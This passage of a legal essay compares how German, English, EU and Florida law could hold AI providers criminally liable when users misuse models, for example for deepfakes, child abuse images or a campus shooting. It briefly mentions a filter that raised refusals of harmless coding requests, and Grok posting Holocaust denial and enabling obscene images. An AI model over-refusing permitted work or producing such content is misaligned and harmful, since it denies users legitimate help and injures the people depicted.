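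Prosecutors charged the eight defendants with aiding these crimes, but the courts acquitted them on those charges. The defendants knew most customers were using the servers for some kind of crime, and they did not care. When they provided the servers, however, they did not know what the particular customers were doing. Accepting that unknown people might commit unspecified internet crimes was not conditional intent to aid any one of those crimes. Learning about a marketplace after providing its servers could not make the earlier help criminal.

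The defendants were still convicted of belonging to a criminal organisation, and all but one, who received a suspended sentence, went to prison. Their business plan was to keep hosting customers even after learning of specific crimes, and the court regarded that as aiding. It also refused to treat their service as neutral, because they promised to shield customers from the police, which ordinary hosts do not do.

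Safferling (2023) explains in *Doppelter Gehilfenvorsatz bei Bereitstellen von IT-Infrastruktur für Betreiber illegaler Handelsplattformen im Internet* that the court saw no need to relax the rule for cybercrime and left any gap for the legislature to fill. Germany's parliament had already introduced section 127 of the Criminal Code, which since October 2021 has punished people who run criminal trading platforms on the internet. The bill that introduced the section, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 19/28175*, covers only platforms whose purpose is to enable or promote certain crimes. To deal with suppliers who did not care what their customers did, legislators chose a test based on the platform's purpose.

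The English and German rules are strict about different things:

| | Serious Crime Act, s.46 | German aiding law |
|---|---|---|
| How sure must the supplier be? | He believes that someone will commit an offence. | He thinks it possible and accepts it; an ordinary service usually requires more. |
| How specific must the crime be? | One of several offences, and he need not know which | He must recognise the kind of wrong and what it attacks. |
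| Must a crime follow? | No | Yes |
| What protects ordinary suppliers? | They can prove that they acted reasonably. | Courts treat everyday conduct as neutral. |

A chatbot company that is certain some of its users are committing fraud, but knows no details, faces a greater risk of criminal liability in England than in Germany. The reverse may be true for a small developer who thinks it merely possible that someone will use his model to make child abuse images, and accepts that risk.

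### The Passau and Bavarian study

The most detailed application of conditional intent to AI concerns child sexual abuse material. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues asked who is guilty under German law when someone makes such material with an image model. Thomas Goger works at Bavaria's central office for prosecuting cybercrime.

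They knew of no criminal proceedings against a provider, so they wrote a hypothetical case. A user in Germany downloads a general-purpose model that produces realistic images, and deliberately makes abuse material with it on his own computer. The terms of use do not forbid this. The developer used state-of-the-art moderation when training the model, but has no control over it after release and stores none of the images.

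The team then varied eleven properties of this scenario, including who had modified the model, its purpose, whether it was a download or a hosted service, where the people and servers were, the terms of use, the quality of moderation, and whether the provider stored, shared or sold what users made. Two prosecutors and two legal scholars analysed the scenarios separately. Computer scientists compared their answers, and the lawyers resolved their differences in joint meetings. Because the results are the agreed answers, they are better evidence that a reading of the law is defensible than of how often experts would reach it independently.

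The user commits the main offence. Whoever is responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding the user, but only if they act with intent, since negligence is not enough. German criminal law does not punish companies, so the defendant would be an individual, such as an independent developer, a researcher or the company's legal representative. Ordinary employees would generally not be responsible.

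If someone else has modified the model, liability shifts mainly to the last person who modified it, because the original developer is further from the crime. But the original developer can still be liable if their own contribution made the misuse possible.

The quality of the provider's moderation matters most. A charge of aiding is unlikely to succeed if state-of-the-art measures reduce the risk to a level that criminal law tolerates. If moderation is missing or out of date, prosecutors may argue that the provider consciously accepted the risk, which would amount to conditional intent. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues count clean training data, refusal training, adversarial testing and monitoring after release among the relevant measures.

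The moderation must be up to date when the user gets access to the model. This means at every request for a hosted service, and at download for an open-weight model, which may be years after publication. A researcher who leaves a model in a permanent archive may therefore fall below the standard because safeguards elsewhere have improved. For this reason, the paper recommends hosted models over downloads, and removal policies for archives.

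Forbidding abuse material in the terms of use does not make a provider immune. The authors argue that the ban can even help prove that the provider foresaw the risk and accepted it. Their argument is stronger for foresight than for acceptance, because a provider that bans a use has at least objected to it. The evidence of indifference is stronger if the provider doesn't enforce the ban.

German prosecutors can pursue this crime even when it happens entirely abroad and involves no Germans. Restricting a model to drawings does not remove the supplier's legal risk, because a user who intends to distribute drawn abuse material may still commit an offence. A model's general purpose makes little difference, but advertising its ability to make nude images can help prove intent, and a stated purpose of making abuse material shows intent clearly.

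A provider that hosts its model may learn more about its users and then have to act. It is not automatically guilty if its servers hold abuse material it doesn't know about, but once it knows, it must promptly block or remove the material. If it knowingly shares or sells such images, it may become the main offender in distributing them.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only one offence in one country's law, that other experts might read that law differently, and that a conviction would need a prosecutor and judges who agreed with them. They recall that a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a suspended two-year sentence in 1998 because users had accessed abuse material through the internet provider. A higher court overturned the conviction the next year, but legislation did not settle the matter until 2007.

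Under the Federal Court's case law on aiding, a provider could raise two arguments against liability. The first is that its conduct was neutral, since someone who offers an ordinary service is normally not liable just for thinking misuse possible. Prosecutors might answer that releasing an image model without the usual safeguards is no more ordinary than the Cyberbunker's hosting. The second is that the provider had no specific crime in mind. That argument is weaker here than in the Cyberbunker case, because a developer who accepts that users will make child abuse images has recognised the kind of wrong involved, whereas the Cyberbunker's operators had not done so when they rented out servers.

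### The objection that everyone foresees misuse

The main objection to this approach is that every provider foresees some misuse. This objection also underlies the purpose test. If foresight alone made a provider guilty, popular companies could avoid guilt only by shutting down or by deliberately not thinking about their users.

Supporters reply that the supplier must also have had no right to take the risk it foresaw. In English law, that question falls under section 50, and the study's lawyers ask whether moderation has reduced the risk to a tolerable level. If two image companies are equally sure that some users will try to make abuse material, only the one that released its model without a filter has taken an unjustified risk.

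This reply defeats the objection in its simple form, but it creates other problems. If all large providers foresee misuse, foresight cannot distinguish the guilty from the innocent, so guilt depends almost entirely on their precautions. A jury would have to decide, after the harm, how much filtering was enough. Providers would find that decision difficult to predict because the state of the art changes every few months. This approach is also hard on small developers, which was Howard's worry.

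The case for punishing suppliers who accept that misuse is likely is strongest where a precaution is inexpensive and barely affects honest users. Filtering out abuse images is close to an ideal example, because hardly anyone has a lawful reason to ask for them. Filtering out attack code is a poor example, because penetration testers need it too. Anthropic's new filter for Fable, for instance, increased refusals of harmless coding requests. A company may have a respectable reason not to install such a filter, even if it foresees the same crimes as a company that does.

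Mojica-Hanke and colleagues acknowledge that German law contains no express duty to moderate. They infer one from the possibility that failing to take precautions could count as intentional help. They suggest that legislators might state the duty explicitly and specify the consequences of breaking it, or clarify which low-risk uses need less moderation, so that researchers and start-ups do not commit crimes by accident.

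## The case for an objective test with a safeguards defence

Lawyers who rely on conditional intent must infer a duty to take precautions from what the supplier must have accepted. A legislature can instead write that duty into the offence. Courts then judge the supply as a reasonable person would see it, regardless of what the supplier wanted or believed, and acquit anyone who did enough to prevent misuse. Britain did this in 2026 for software that makes fake nude images, and the European Union adopted a regulatory version the same year.

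Under this model, prosecutors do not have to prove what managers thought about customers they had never met. A jury can convict managers who skipped a week's work on a filter, whatever they hoped would happen. The model also gives companies a legal reason to take precautions, which a purpose test does not, because a company that spends heavily on filters gets legal protection.

### Fake nude images: section 66I

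Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* added section 66I to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, in force since 29 June 2026. Section 66I makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images", which are realistic fake images of an adult who appears naked or in a sexual situation. A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so the offence covers a website that never gives its users any software.

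The prosecution must prove that the defendant made or supplied the thing, and that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would say it was made or supplied for use as such a generator. Suppose a student publishes an app that redraws people in different clothes, and its menu includes the option "none". She says she built it for fashion shops and never thought about users uploading photographs of strangers. That does not help her on this point. The jury would look at the menu, the advertising and the sample pictures, and could probably consider what most customers do with the app.

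The definition of a generator does not mention consent, so it covers even a tool that makes fake nudes only of models who have agreed to it. The tool's maker has to rely on the defence in subsection (4), which requires the defendant to prove that he "took all reasonable steps" to prevent anyone from using the tool to create such images of people without their consent. For a business with paid models, this might mean checking that the face in each uploaded photograph belongs to a model who has signed an agreement.

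The maximum sentence is three years. An offender sentenced to at least twelve months also becomes subject to the notification rules for sex offenders. If a company commits the offence, so does any director or manager who consented to or connived at it. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) adds that the same Act makes a company guilty of any crime that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority. British citizens and companies can also commit the offence abroad.

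People who use these tools commit separate offences. Creating such an image without consent, or asking someone else to create one, has been a crime since 6 February 2026 under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*.

### Child abuse images: section 46A

Parliament chose a different rule for tools that make child sexual abuse images. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds section 46A to the 2003 Act. Under the new section, it is an offence to make or adapt a thing to create such images or to help someone create them, or to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. The maximum sentence is five years.

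Section 46A has no reasonable-person clause, so courts will have to decide how to tell what a thing was made for. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes the intended targets as offenders who take an off-the-shelf image model, train it further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sometimes sell the result. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse material online, discovered one web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

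According to the factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The section contains no exemption for developers, so that assurance depends on the words "made or adapted". The company in the previous section launched an image generator without a filter to meet its deadline, but it made the model for pictures in general. Its managers would therefore fall outside the offence that deals specifically with abuse images. Prosecutors would have to use the Serious Crime Act instead, under which the managers could argue that they had acted reasonably.

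A person who possesses or supplies such a generator has a defence if he proves that he did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. A person who merely possesses one also has a defence if someone sent it to him without being asked and he did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Makers have neither defence. Taking reasonable steps is not a defence for anyone, so a reseller with cause to suspect what he is selling is guilty however carefully he checks his customers.

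Under both section 46A and section 66I, a host's guilt still depends on knowledge. A company that stores files for its users does not commit the offence if it did not know that a file was or contained a generator, and it promptly removed the file or blocked access once it found out. The exemption covers only information that users provide, so a company cannot rely on it for its own model.

As of late August 2026, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* listed section 46A as not yet in force, and no order bringing it into force appears to have followed.

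### Permission to test

A developer who wants to know whether its model will produce child abuse images has to ask it for one, and if the filter fails, the tester has made an illegal image. The UK government acknowledged in its press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) that criminal liability for creating and possessing the images prevented developers from running such tests, and that charities could have the images removed only after someone had made and shared them.

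The Act therefore lets ministers authorise testers, including AI companies and the Internet Watch Foundation, to possess abuse-image generators for approved purposes, such as finding out what the models can do. The government said the power would also let organisations check a model's protections against extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images, and that a group of experts would help design safeguards for the testers and the data.

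This permission matters to the argument for a safeguards defence because a company can hardly prove that its precautions were adequate if the law forbids it to test them. But it applies only to organisations that ministers choose, so a hobbyist who releases an image model still cannot lawfully test its safeguards.

### The European ban

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added two practices to those that Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits. Both prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026.

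The first, point (ba), covers AI systems that generate or manipulate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or that person in sexually explicit activities. It applies when the person has not given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The second, point (bb), covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, except where national law recognises a right to do so.

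A new paragraph, 1a, then limits what this means for providers. Putting such a system on the market or into service is prohibited only in two situations:

- Generating or manipulating the material is "the intended purpose of the AI system".
- The system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make it "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" that would reliably prevent it and correct observed or reported misuse.

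A lack of safety measures is therefore not enough by itself. When negotiators reached a provisional deal in May, the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) listed missing safety measures as a separate ground for the ban. Under the final text, the prohibited output must also be foreseeable and reproducible, so a program that draws only maps needs no nudity filter. This condition will rarely help the provider of a model that can draw realistic people, so the dispute will usually be about the model's safeguards.

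The regulation's introductory recitals give examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, abuse detection, and a procedure for acting on complaints. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, allowing for foreseeable attempts to get round them. A provider that keeps control of its system by offering it through a website may also have to track and report misuse. A system meant for making nude images must have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown.

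Users breach the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material, but purpose is irrelevant for providers in the second situation.

Breaching the ban is not a criminal offence. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce it with administrative fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Member states may add criminal penalties, and the same conduct may break their existing criminal laws. However, they must not punish someone twice for it.

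On 3 December, the day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too soon to judge a law, but this one will be hard to enforce against many of these sites. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found that about one in six of the women were depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes. They concluded that most of the harm is on small sites, often offshore, and recommended duties for the hosts, payment companies and app stores that serve them.

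### Three tools under the three rules

The first example is a nudification app, which turns a user's photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. Section 66I was written for this kind of app. The operator would be guilty unless he proved that he had taken all reasonable steps to exclude women who had not consented, and an operator whose app accepts any photograph from anyone has taken hardly any. The EU ban applies because undressing people is the app's intended purpose. Section 46A would apply only if someone had made or adapted the app for images of children.

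The second tool is a general image model that its provider hosts, with filters that block nude images of real people. A reasonable person would probably conclude, partly because of the filters, that the provider supplies it for making pictures. Kingsley Napley reads section 66I as aimed at software designed to strip the clothes from images of real people, which also suggests that this provider would not be liable. If a court disagreed, the provider's defence would rest mainly on the filters. In the EU, the provider complies as long as the filters are adequate and it corrects the failures it learns about.

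The company's position can change after launch. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) describes how an update to the image-editing tools of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, opened a loophole that let users make obscene images of innocent people. Suppose that happened to this company and it left the feature running for a month because it was popular. Each extra day would make it easier to argue that the company was now supplying the feature for that use, and harder for the company to prove that it had taken every reasonable step.

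The third tool is an open-weight image model. A stranger downloads it, trains it on nude photographs and publishes the altered version as an undressing tool. He is guilty under section 66I because he has adapted and supplied a thing, and in the EU he has become a provider himself. If he trained it on abuse images to make more of them, his conduct is what section 46A was written to cover.

The original developer's position is less clear. Under section 66I, a developer who cleaned the training data and added refusal training before release has a good defence, since nobody can take reasonable steps to control a file that is already on other people's computers. Under the EU ban, much depends on whether the stranger's further training was a "significant technical modification". It sounds like one, but once he has published the result as a small add-on file, the next user may need only a few clicks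 to install it.

Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, an article for a Swedish digital-rights site, questions whether distributing only a model's parameters counts as supplying an AI "system", the term used in the ban. The AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not apply to prohibited practices. Shultz and colleagues want the EU rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models, whereas AlgorithmWatch (2026), a Berlin organisation that studies automated decision-making, argued before the final deal that open-source providers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when others misuse their systems or break through the safeguards. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027.

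Many open-weight developers have not taken even basic precautions. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reported on a European watchdog's study of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. Seven of nine leading image tools there undressed a woman in response to a plain prompt, and only 3 per cent of a larger group had any moderation. Those seven tools needed no modification, so their developers could not rely on the words about technical modification. Hugging Face itself would be exempt under section 66I until it knew that a particular file was a generator, and a report naming the files could give it that knowledge.

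| | Section 66I | Section 46A, once in force | EU ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudification app | Guilty, unless the operator proves all reasonable steps | Guilty only if someone made or adapted it for abuse images | Prohibited, unless it reliably secures consent |
| Hosted general model with filters | Probably no offence | No offence | Allowed if the safeguards are adequate |
| Open-weight model, original developer | Probably no offence if it took precautions before release | No offence | Unclear; depends on how much modification misuse requires |
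| Open-weight model, person who retrains it to undress people | Guilty | Guilty only if he adapted it for abuse images | Prohibited |

### The presumption of innocence

Since *Woolmington v DPP* (1935), the prosecution in English law has had to prove guilt unless Parliament provides otherwise. Section 66I provides otherwise on whether a company took all reasonable steps, which will often be the point that matters most. A defendant who has to "prove" something normally has to show that it is more likely than not. If jurors think it exactly as likely as not that the company took all reasonable steps, they must convict, even though they have a serious doubt about whether it did anything wrong.

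The usual reply is that the company knows which precautions it considered and why it rejected some, while the prosecution would have to disprove an open-ended list. The prosecution must first prove that a reasonable person would have taken the thing for a nude-image generator, which should keep ordinary software companies out of court.

British courts cannot strike down a reverse burden, but under the Human Rights Act 1998 they can sometimes read "prove" as "produce some evidence", which leaves the prosecution to disprove the defence. In *R v Lambert* (2001), a man found with cocaine in his bag had to prove that he neither believed, suspected nor had reason to suspect that it was a drug. He faced life imprisonment, and the House of Lords, then the highest court, said such a defendant should only have to produce enough evidence to raise the issue. In *Davies v Health and Safety Executive*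 (2002), the Court of Appeal left the full burden on an employer, who had to prove that he had done everything reasonably practicable to keep people safe. The employer had chosen to run the business, knew what precautions he had taken and faced only a fine.

Section 66I resembles the employer's case in what the defendant must prove, but the defendant can go to prison and be treated as a sex offender afterwards, so a court could reasonably decide either way. The burden in section 46A may be more vulnerable, because its defence of having no cause to suspect is very close to the one in *Lambert*.

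Parliament could also have chosen the milder evidential burden, which it used for car-theft devices in the same Act. An image company would still have to disclose its test results and explain its filters, which is most of what a reverse burden achieves. A reverse burden also makes the company lose when the evidence is evenly balanced, and that is hard to justify for an offence that carries three years in prison.

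The EU ban raises less difficulty. Inadequate safeguards are part of the breach, so the authority presumably has to prove that the safeguards were inadequate, although a provider without records will struggle to show that its measures "demonstrably" work.

A second complaint is that the offence requires too little fault. The student with the fashion app may never have seen the danger, in which case she will not have taken steps against it. She could then go to prison for negligence, whereas the *Model Penal Code* requires at least recklessness by default. Supporters can answer that the offence covers one narrow kind of product, and that anyone who builds software to remove people's clothes in images should think about who those people might be. That answer is persuasive for this product but would be much less so for a general rule about software.

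### How much is "all"?

The defence requires *all* reasonable steps, so on a strict reading it fails if a company missed even one. Section 66I does not list these steps, so a small developer cannot easily tell whether it must buy a commercial filter, hire moderators or check its users' identities. The answer may also change within months as better filters appear.

For decades, employers in Britain have worked under a duty to do what is reasonably practicable, and a fixed list of steps would soon go out of date. But the employer in *Davies* could look to an established regulator and a large body of guidance. The EU's recitals provide some comparable guidance for image models, and a British defendant could cite them as evidence of good practice, though they do not bind an English court.

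The British defence is more generous than the EU rule in one respect. It depends on what the company did, so a company with a good filter is not guilty merely because a user gets past it. The EU safeguards must "reliably prevent" the output, which sounds closer to a test of results, and determined attackers often defeat current safeguards. The recitals soften this by accepting measures that sufficiently reduce the likelihood of that output.

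### Beyond images

An offence modelled on section 66I could cover hacking or fraud. For example, it could be a crime to supply a thing for use as a generator of attack code, with a defence for suppliers who took all reasonable steps to prevent unauthorised attacks. Prosecutors would no longer need to prove what a seller believed about his customers, and courts would no longer need to decide what "likely" means.

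Fake nudes suit this kind of rule because a filter can recognise a naked body. A filter can also recognise attack code, but using that code is a crime only if the system's owner hasn't given permission, and the code doesn't show whether they have. A fake nude doesn't show whether the person depicted consented either, so the EU requires a way to collect consent. A provider of a specialised hacking model could similarly ask for proof that a client had authorised the test. A general coding assistant would have to ask for the same proof from a programmer checking his own website.

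Fraud is even harder, because a scam message and a genuine message from a bank can be word for word the same. A reasonable person could identify someone selling scam scripts on a criminal forum, but existing fraud offences already cover that seller. The rule would require everyone else to take steps that nobody can yet describe.

Ministers may be able to act without a new offence. According to Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the Act lets the government make regulations to reduce the risks of illegal AI-generated content and limit the use of AI in committing crimes. These regulations could set out the precautions expected for each kind of misuse before anyone is prosecuted for failing to take them.

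## Charging the company as an accomplice, or leaving misuse to civil law

Britain and the European Union's newest rules apply to tools that make images, not to a chatbot that tells a gunman when a building will be crowded. A prosecutor who wants to charge the chatbot's provider therefore has to use the older law of accomplices, as Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is trying to do. Others think criminal law is unsuited to such cases and would leave them to civil courts or regulators.

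### The Florida State University investigation

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded several others near the student union of Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there, with murder and intend to seek the death penalty, according to Fortune (2026). A year later Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He said that Ikner had asked the chatbot which gun and ammunition to use, and when to go to campus to find more people. He also said that prosecutors would charge a person with murder for giving the same answers (Michigan Public, *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*, 2026).

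OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers, that the information was widely available on the internet, and that the chatbot had not encouraged anything illegal. The availability of the information is a weak defence to an accomplice charge. Someone who tells a gunman when a building fills up has helped him, even if the gunman could have read the times on a posted timetable. The lack of encouragement matters more, because encouragement would be evidence of intent.

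Florida requires accomplices to have intent, although the statute doesn't mention it. Under *Principal in first degree* (2024), section 777.011 of the Florida Statutes, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be punished as if they had carried it out, provided that someone commits or attempts it. The intent requirement appears in the standard jury instruction, which the First District Court of Appeal quoted in *Orinthid Jabbar Hayes, v. State of Florida* (2013). The helper must have had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done", and must have done or said something that was meant to help and did help. Hayes, a convicted robber, had objected to a different part of the instruction, and the court held that it was consistent with the statute.

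Uthmeier has described his inquiry in terms that do not meet this standard. He said prosecutors would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what", and that people should be held accountable if they knew such events might happen and carried on for profit. Carrying on with that knowledge could be recklessness, or conditional intent in Germany, and failing to do what one should have done is negligence. A Florida jury that followed the instruction could not convict on either basis. Uthmeier acknowledged that he was not sure OpenAI had any criminal liability.

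*Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) lists the records that the Florida Attorney General's Office demanded. They are OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users who threaten others or themselves and on reporting crimes to the police, along with organisation charts and the names of everyone working on ChatGPT on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting. These records could identify who was responsible for a policy and when it changed, but they are unlikely to show that anyone wanted a shooting. The office's demand does not include internal messages or safety-test results, which would reveal more about what managers thought.

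The attorney general later expanded the investigation to a second case, in which a man accused of killing two doctoral students at the University of South Florida had allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body. As of early December 2026, it does not appear that OpenAI has been charged. Ikner's trial was due to start in October but was delayed until June 2027 (Chaney, 2026, *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*).

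### Whose mind is the company's?

A company can know or want something only through the people who act for it, and legal systems differ on which people count.

Under a rule called *respondeat superior*, American federal courts hold a company guilty of a crime if an employee commits it within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court approved this rule in 1909, when it upheld the conviction of a railway whose traffic managers had arranged illegal rebates for sugar shippers. The company can be guilty even if the employee is junior or company policy forbade the conduct. Many states use a narrower rule based on the *Model Penal Code*, under which the directors or a senior manager must usually have authorised the crime or recklessly tolerated it.

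Under the federal rule, a single moderator who reads a user's plan and deliberately helps him could make the whole company guilty. But such a case is hard to prosecute because moderators hardly ever want to help. In February 2026 an attacker in British Columbia killed eight people. OpenAI had banned the suspect's account months earlier, and the Wall Street Journal reported that staff had been alarmed enough to consider telling the police, but that the company decided against it. Those employees apparently knew a good deal about the user, but their alarm suggests that they feared an attack rather than wanted one.

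A prosecutor might also try to add together what several employees knew. In a 1987 case about a bank that had failed to report large cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court let the jury treat the bank as knowing everything its employees collectively knew. Other courts have doubted this approach. It would also be of limited use against a company accused as an accomplice, because combining several people's knowledge does not produce an intention that none of them had.

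In law, a company does not know something merely because its model has processed it, since the rules of attribution cover people who act for the company, not software. This is true even though ChatGPT's answers were relevant to Ikner's questions and the model therefore understood them in an everyday sense. It is also true if a model's written reasoning includes a guess that the user is planning an attack. Similarly, if an alarm goes off in an empty control room, the security firm doesn't know about the burglary until someone looks at the screen.

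Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a related problem in a 2020 civil dispute over trades that two computer programs had made with each other. To decide what one side had known, it considered the programmer's state of mind up to the time of the trades. Applied to a chatbot, the same approach would examine the state of mind of its developers, who did not write its individual answers and never saw the user's question.

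Uthmeier's comparison with a person at the other end of the screen therefore assumes the missing element. Laura Sheppard, a criminal defence specialist who also teaches criminal law, agrees that a person who gave Ikner those answers would be an accomplice, because Ikner had made his intentions clear. But Sheppard (2026), in *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?*, doubts that prosecutors could convict the people behind the model. She compares them to Lauria, who ran a telephone answering service in California in the 1960s. He knew that some customers worked as prostitutes and kept serving them as long as they paid, on the same terms as everyone else. The court held that he had not intended to further their crimes.

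Lauria's case gives AI companies limited reassurance, because prostitution was a misdemeanour and the court left open whether knowledge alone might be enough to make a supplier liable for a serious felony. It suggested that an answering service might be guilty if it kept serving kidnappers who it knew were using it to collect a ransom. A provider accused of helping a murderer would therefore do better to argue that it did not know about the plan. In a civil suit by a woman who blames ChatGPT for encouraging the Florida shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

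### Senior managers in Britain

English law used to make it very hard to convict large companies of crimes that require a guilty mind, because prosecutors had to find a "directing mind", usually a director, who personally had the necessary intent or knowledge. In 1971 the House of Lords held that a Tesco supermarket manager who had failed to notice a pricing mistake was too junior to count as the company. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Bill* explains that a small firm's one or two directors were easy to charge, but responsibility in a large company was so widely shared that prosecutors struggled to identify a directing mind.

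On 29 June, section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 replaced this with the senior-manager rule that also applies to companies supplying fake-nude generators. According to Reed Smith, the rule also covers partnerships, and it is enough for the manager to have apparent authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in decisions about the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, whatever their job title. The fine is unlimited for most serious crimes, and the manager can also go to prison.

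Suppose the head of safety at a chatbot company is not on its board. Her team's reports convince her that users will break into more computers with the chatbot's help, and she approves keeping it running. If that makes her guilty of assisting crime under the Serious Crime Act, the company is now guilty too. Before June, her belief would probably not have counted as the company's.

Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) notes that the section contains no compliance defence, so a company cannot escape liability by proving that it had good procedures. But the underlying crime may have its own defence. If the head of safety proves that she acted reasonably, she has committed no offence, so there is no offence to attribute to her employer.

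The American federal rule and the English one have opposite weaknesses for prosecutors. The federal rule attributes a junior moderator's state of mind to the company, but accomplice liability requires something close to purpose. The English rule does not attribute the moderator's state of mind to the company, but for some English offences a senior manager's belief is enough.

### Germany and France

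German criminal law punishes only individuals, according to the Passau and Bavarian study of image models. A German company may still receive an administrative fine if one of its managers commits a crime connected with its business. The criminal trial would concern the manager's own intent, so the court could not count a moderator's suspicions or a colleague's knowledge toward it.

French law punishes companies for crimes that their governing bodies or representatives commit on their behalf, and it treats anyone who knowingly assists a crime as an accomplice. Paris prosecutors are relying partly on complicity in their inquiry into X, Elon Musk's social network, and its chatbot Grok. The inquiry began in January 2025 with complaints about X's algorithms, and prosecutors extended it after Grok posted Holocaust denial and users made sexual deepfakes with it. In February 2026 investigators searched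 X's offices in Paris. The suspected offences that prosecutors listed included denial of crimes against humanity and complicity in possessing and distributing child abuse images. Prosecutors also summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, for interviews. X has denied wrongdoing.

These were suspicions at the inquiry stage, and prosecutors often drop some before trial. The complicity theory fits X better than it would fit OpenAI in the Florida case, because Grok's images appeared on a public network that the same business runs, where users and regulators could report them. If someone in charge learned that an image was illegal and left it online, they were knowingly helping from then on. The suspected offence of denial is more unusual, because the words were Grok's. To convict anyone, a court would have to connect those words to a person responsible for what the chatbot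 posted.

### Making the chatbot's part in a crime the company's offence

On 8 September 2026 Uthmeier proposed a law that would not require prosecutors to find a guilty employee. He said that "a chatbot cannot be charged", but the company that designed and trained it can. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reported that liability could extend to any business that owns, controls or distributes an AI system that takes part in a crime, including companies with "practical control" over its design, training, deployment or safety settings. The penalties would include fines, payments to victims and court-ordered monitoring. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* adds that a court could suspend the company's activity in the state.

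Uthmeier's office did not publish a full text or specify what knowledge or intent prosecutors would have to prove. The law's effect depends almost entirely on that requirement. If it required conscious intent, the law would add little to Florida's existing law on principals except clearer penalties for companies. If it required no guilty mind, every popular provider would eventually be guilty, however careful it was. American courts often read a mental state into a criminal statute that doesn't specify one, as the Supreme Court did with drug paraphernalia, but a provider could not know in advance which mental state they would choose.

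"Takes part" is just as unclear. A chatbot that gives a gunman the opening hours of a student union has arguably helped him, as the union's own website would have. Legislators would have to decide whether a chatbot takes part only if the user has first revealed his plan. No bill appears to have been filed, and legislators will not consider one until the regular session begins in March 2027, unless someone calls a special session.

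Sheppard suggests a narrower version, which would let prosecutors rely on the "functional equivalent" of a guilty mind where a conversation makes a serious crime highly foreseeable and the chatbot still gives answers that unequivocally help. This resembles the American law on bomb-making instructions, which punishes anyone who teaches a person he knows to be planning an attack. Sheppard's version would not cover the opening-hours case unless the user had made his plan clear.

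Sheppard leaves open whom the state should punish and how, and she worries that prosecutions could hold back careful developers while less ethical ones in rival countries move ahead. The test also raises a fairness problem, because it would apply to the model's conversation but the punishment would fall on a company whose staff might have done everything they reasonably could. Adding a safeguards defence like the one in Britain's law on fake nudes would remove most of that unfairness.

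### Negligence instead of crime

Jeremy Howard's argument for regulating uses, described earlier, weighs against prosecuting providers at all. He would have the state punish the gunman and regulate dangerous applications, such as those in healthcare. This approach works well when a hospital or bank stands between the model and the public. It works less well when a student uses a chatbot alone, because no regulated business is involved except the provider itself.

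The main civil alternative is negligence. A victim must show that the company owed him a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable company, and that this caused his injury. He needs to prove only that each is more likely than not, and any damages go to him. As under Britain's law on fake nudes, the court judges the company's precautions, not its managers' beliefs, so the image company that skipped a week's work on a filter would probably lose.

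Courts have long applied negligence to makers of ordinary products, and the standard can adapt as safeguards improve. It also suits general-purpose models because a court can weigh the benefit of a precaution, such as a filter for attack code, against what honest users would lose. Criminal juries would have to make the same comparison under a recklessness test, but a manager who misjudged which precautions were needed could go to prison, rather than the company paying damages.

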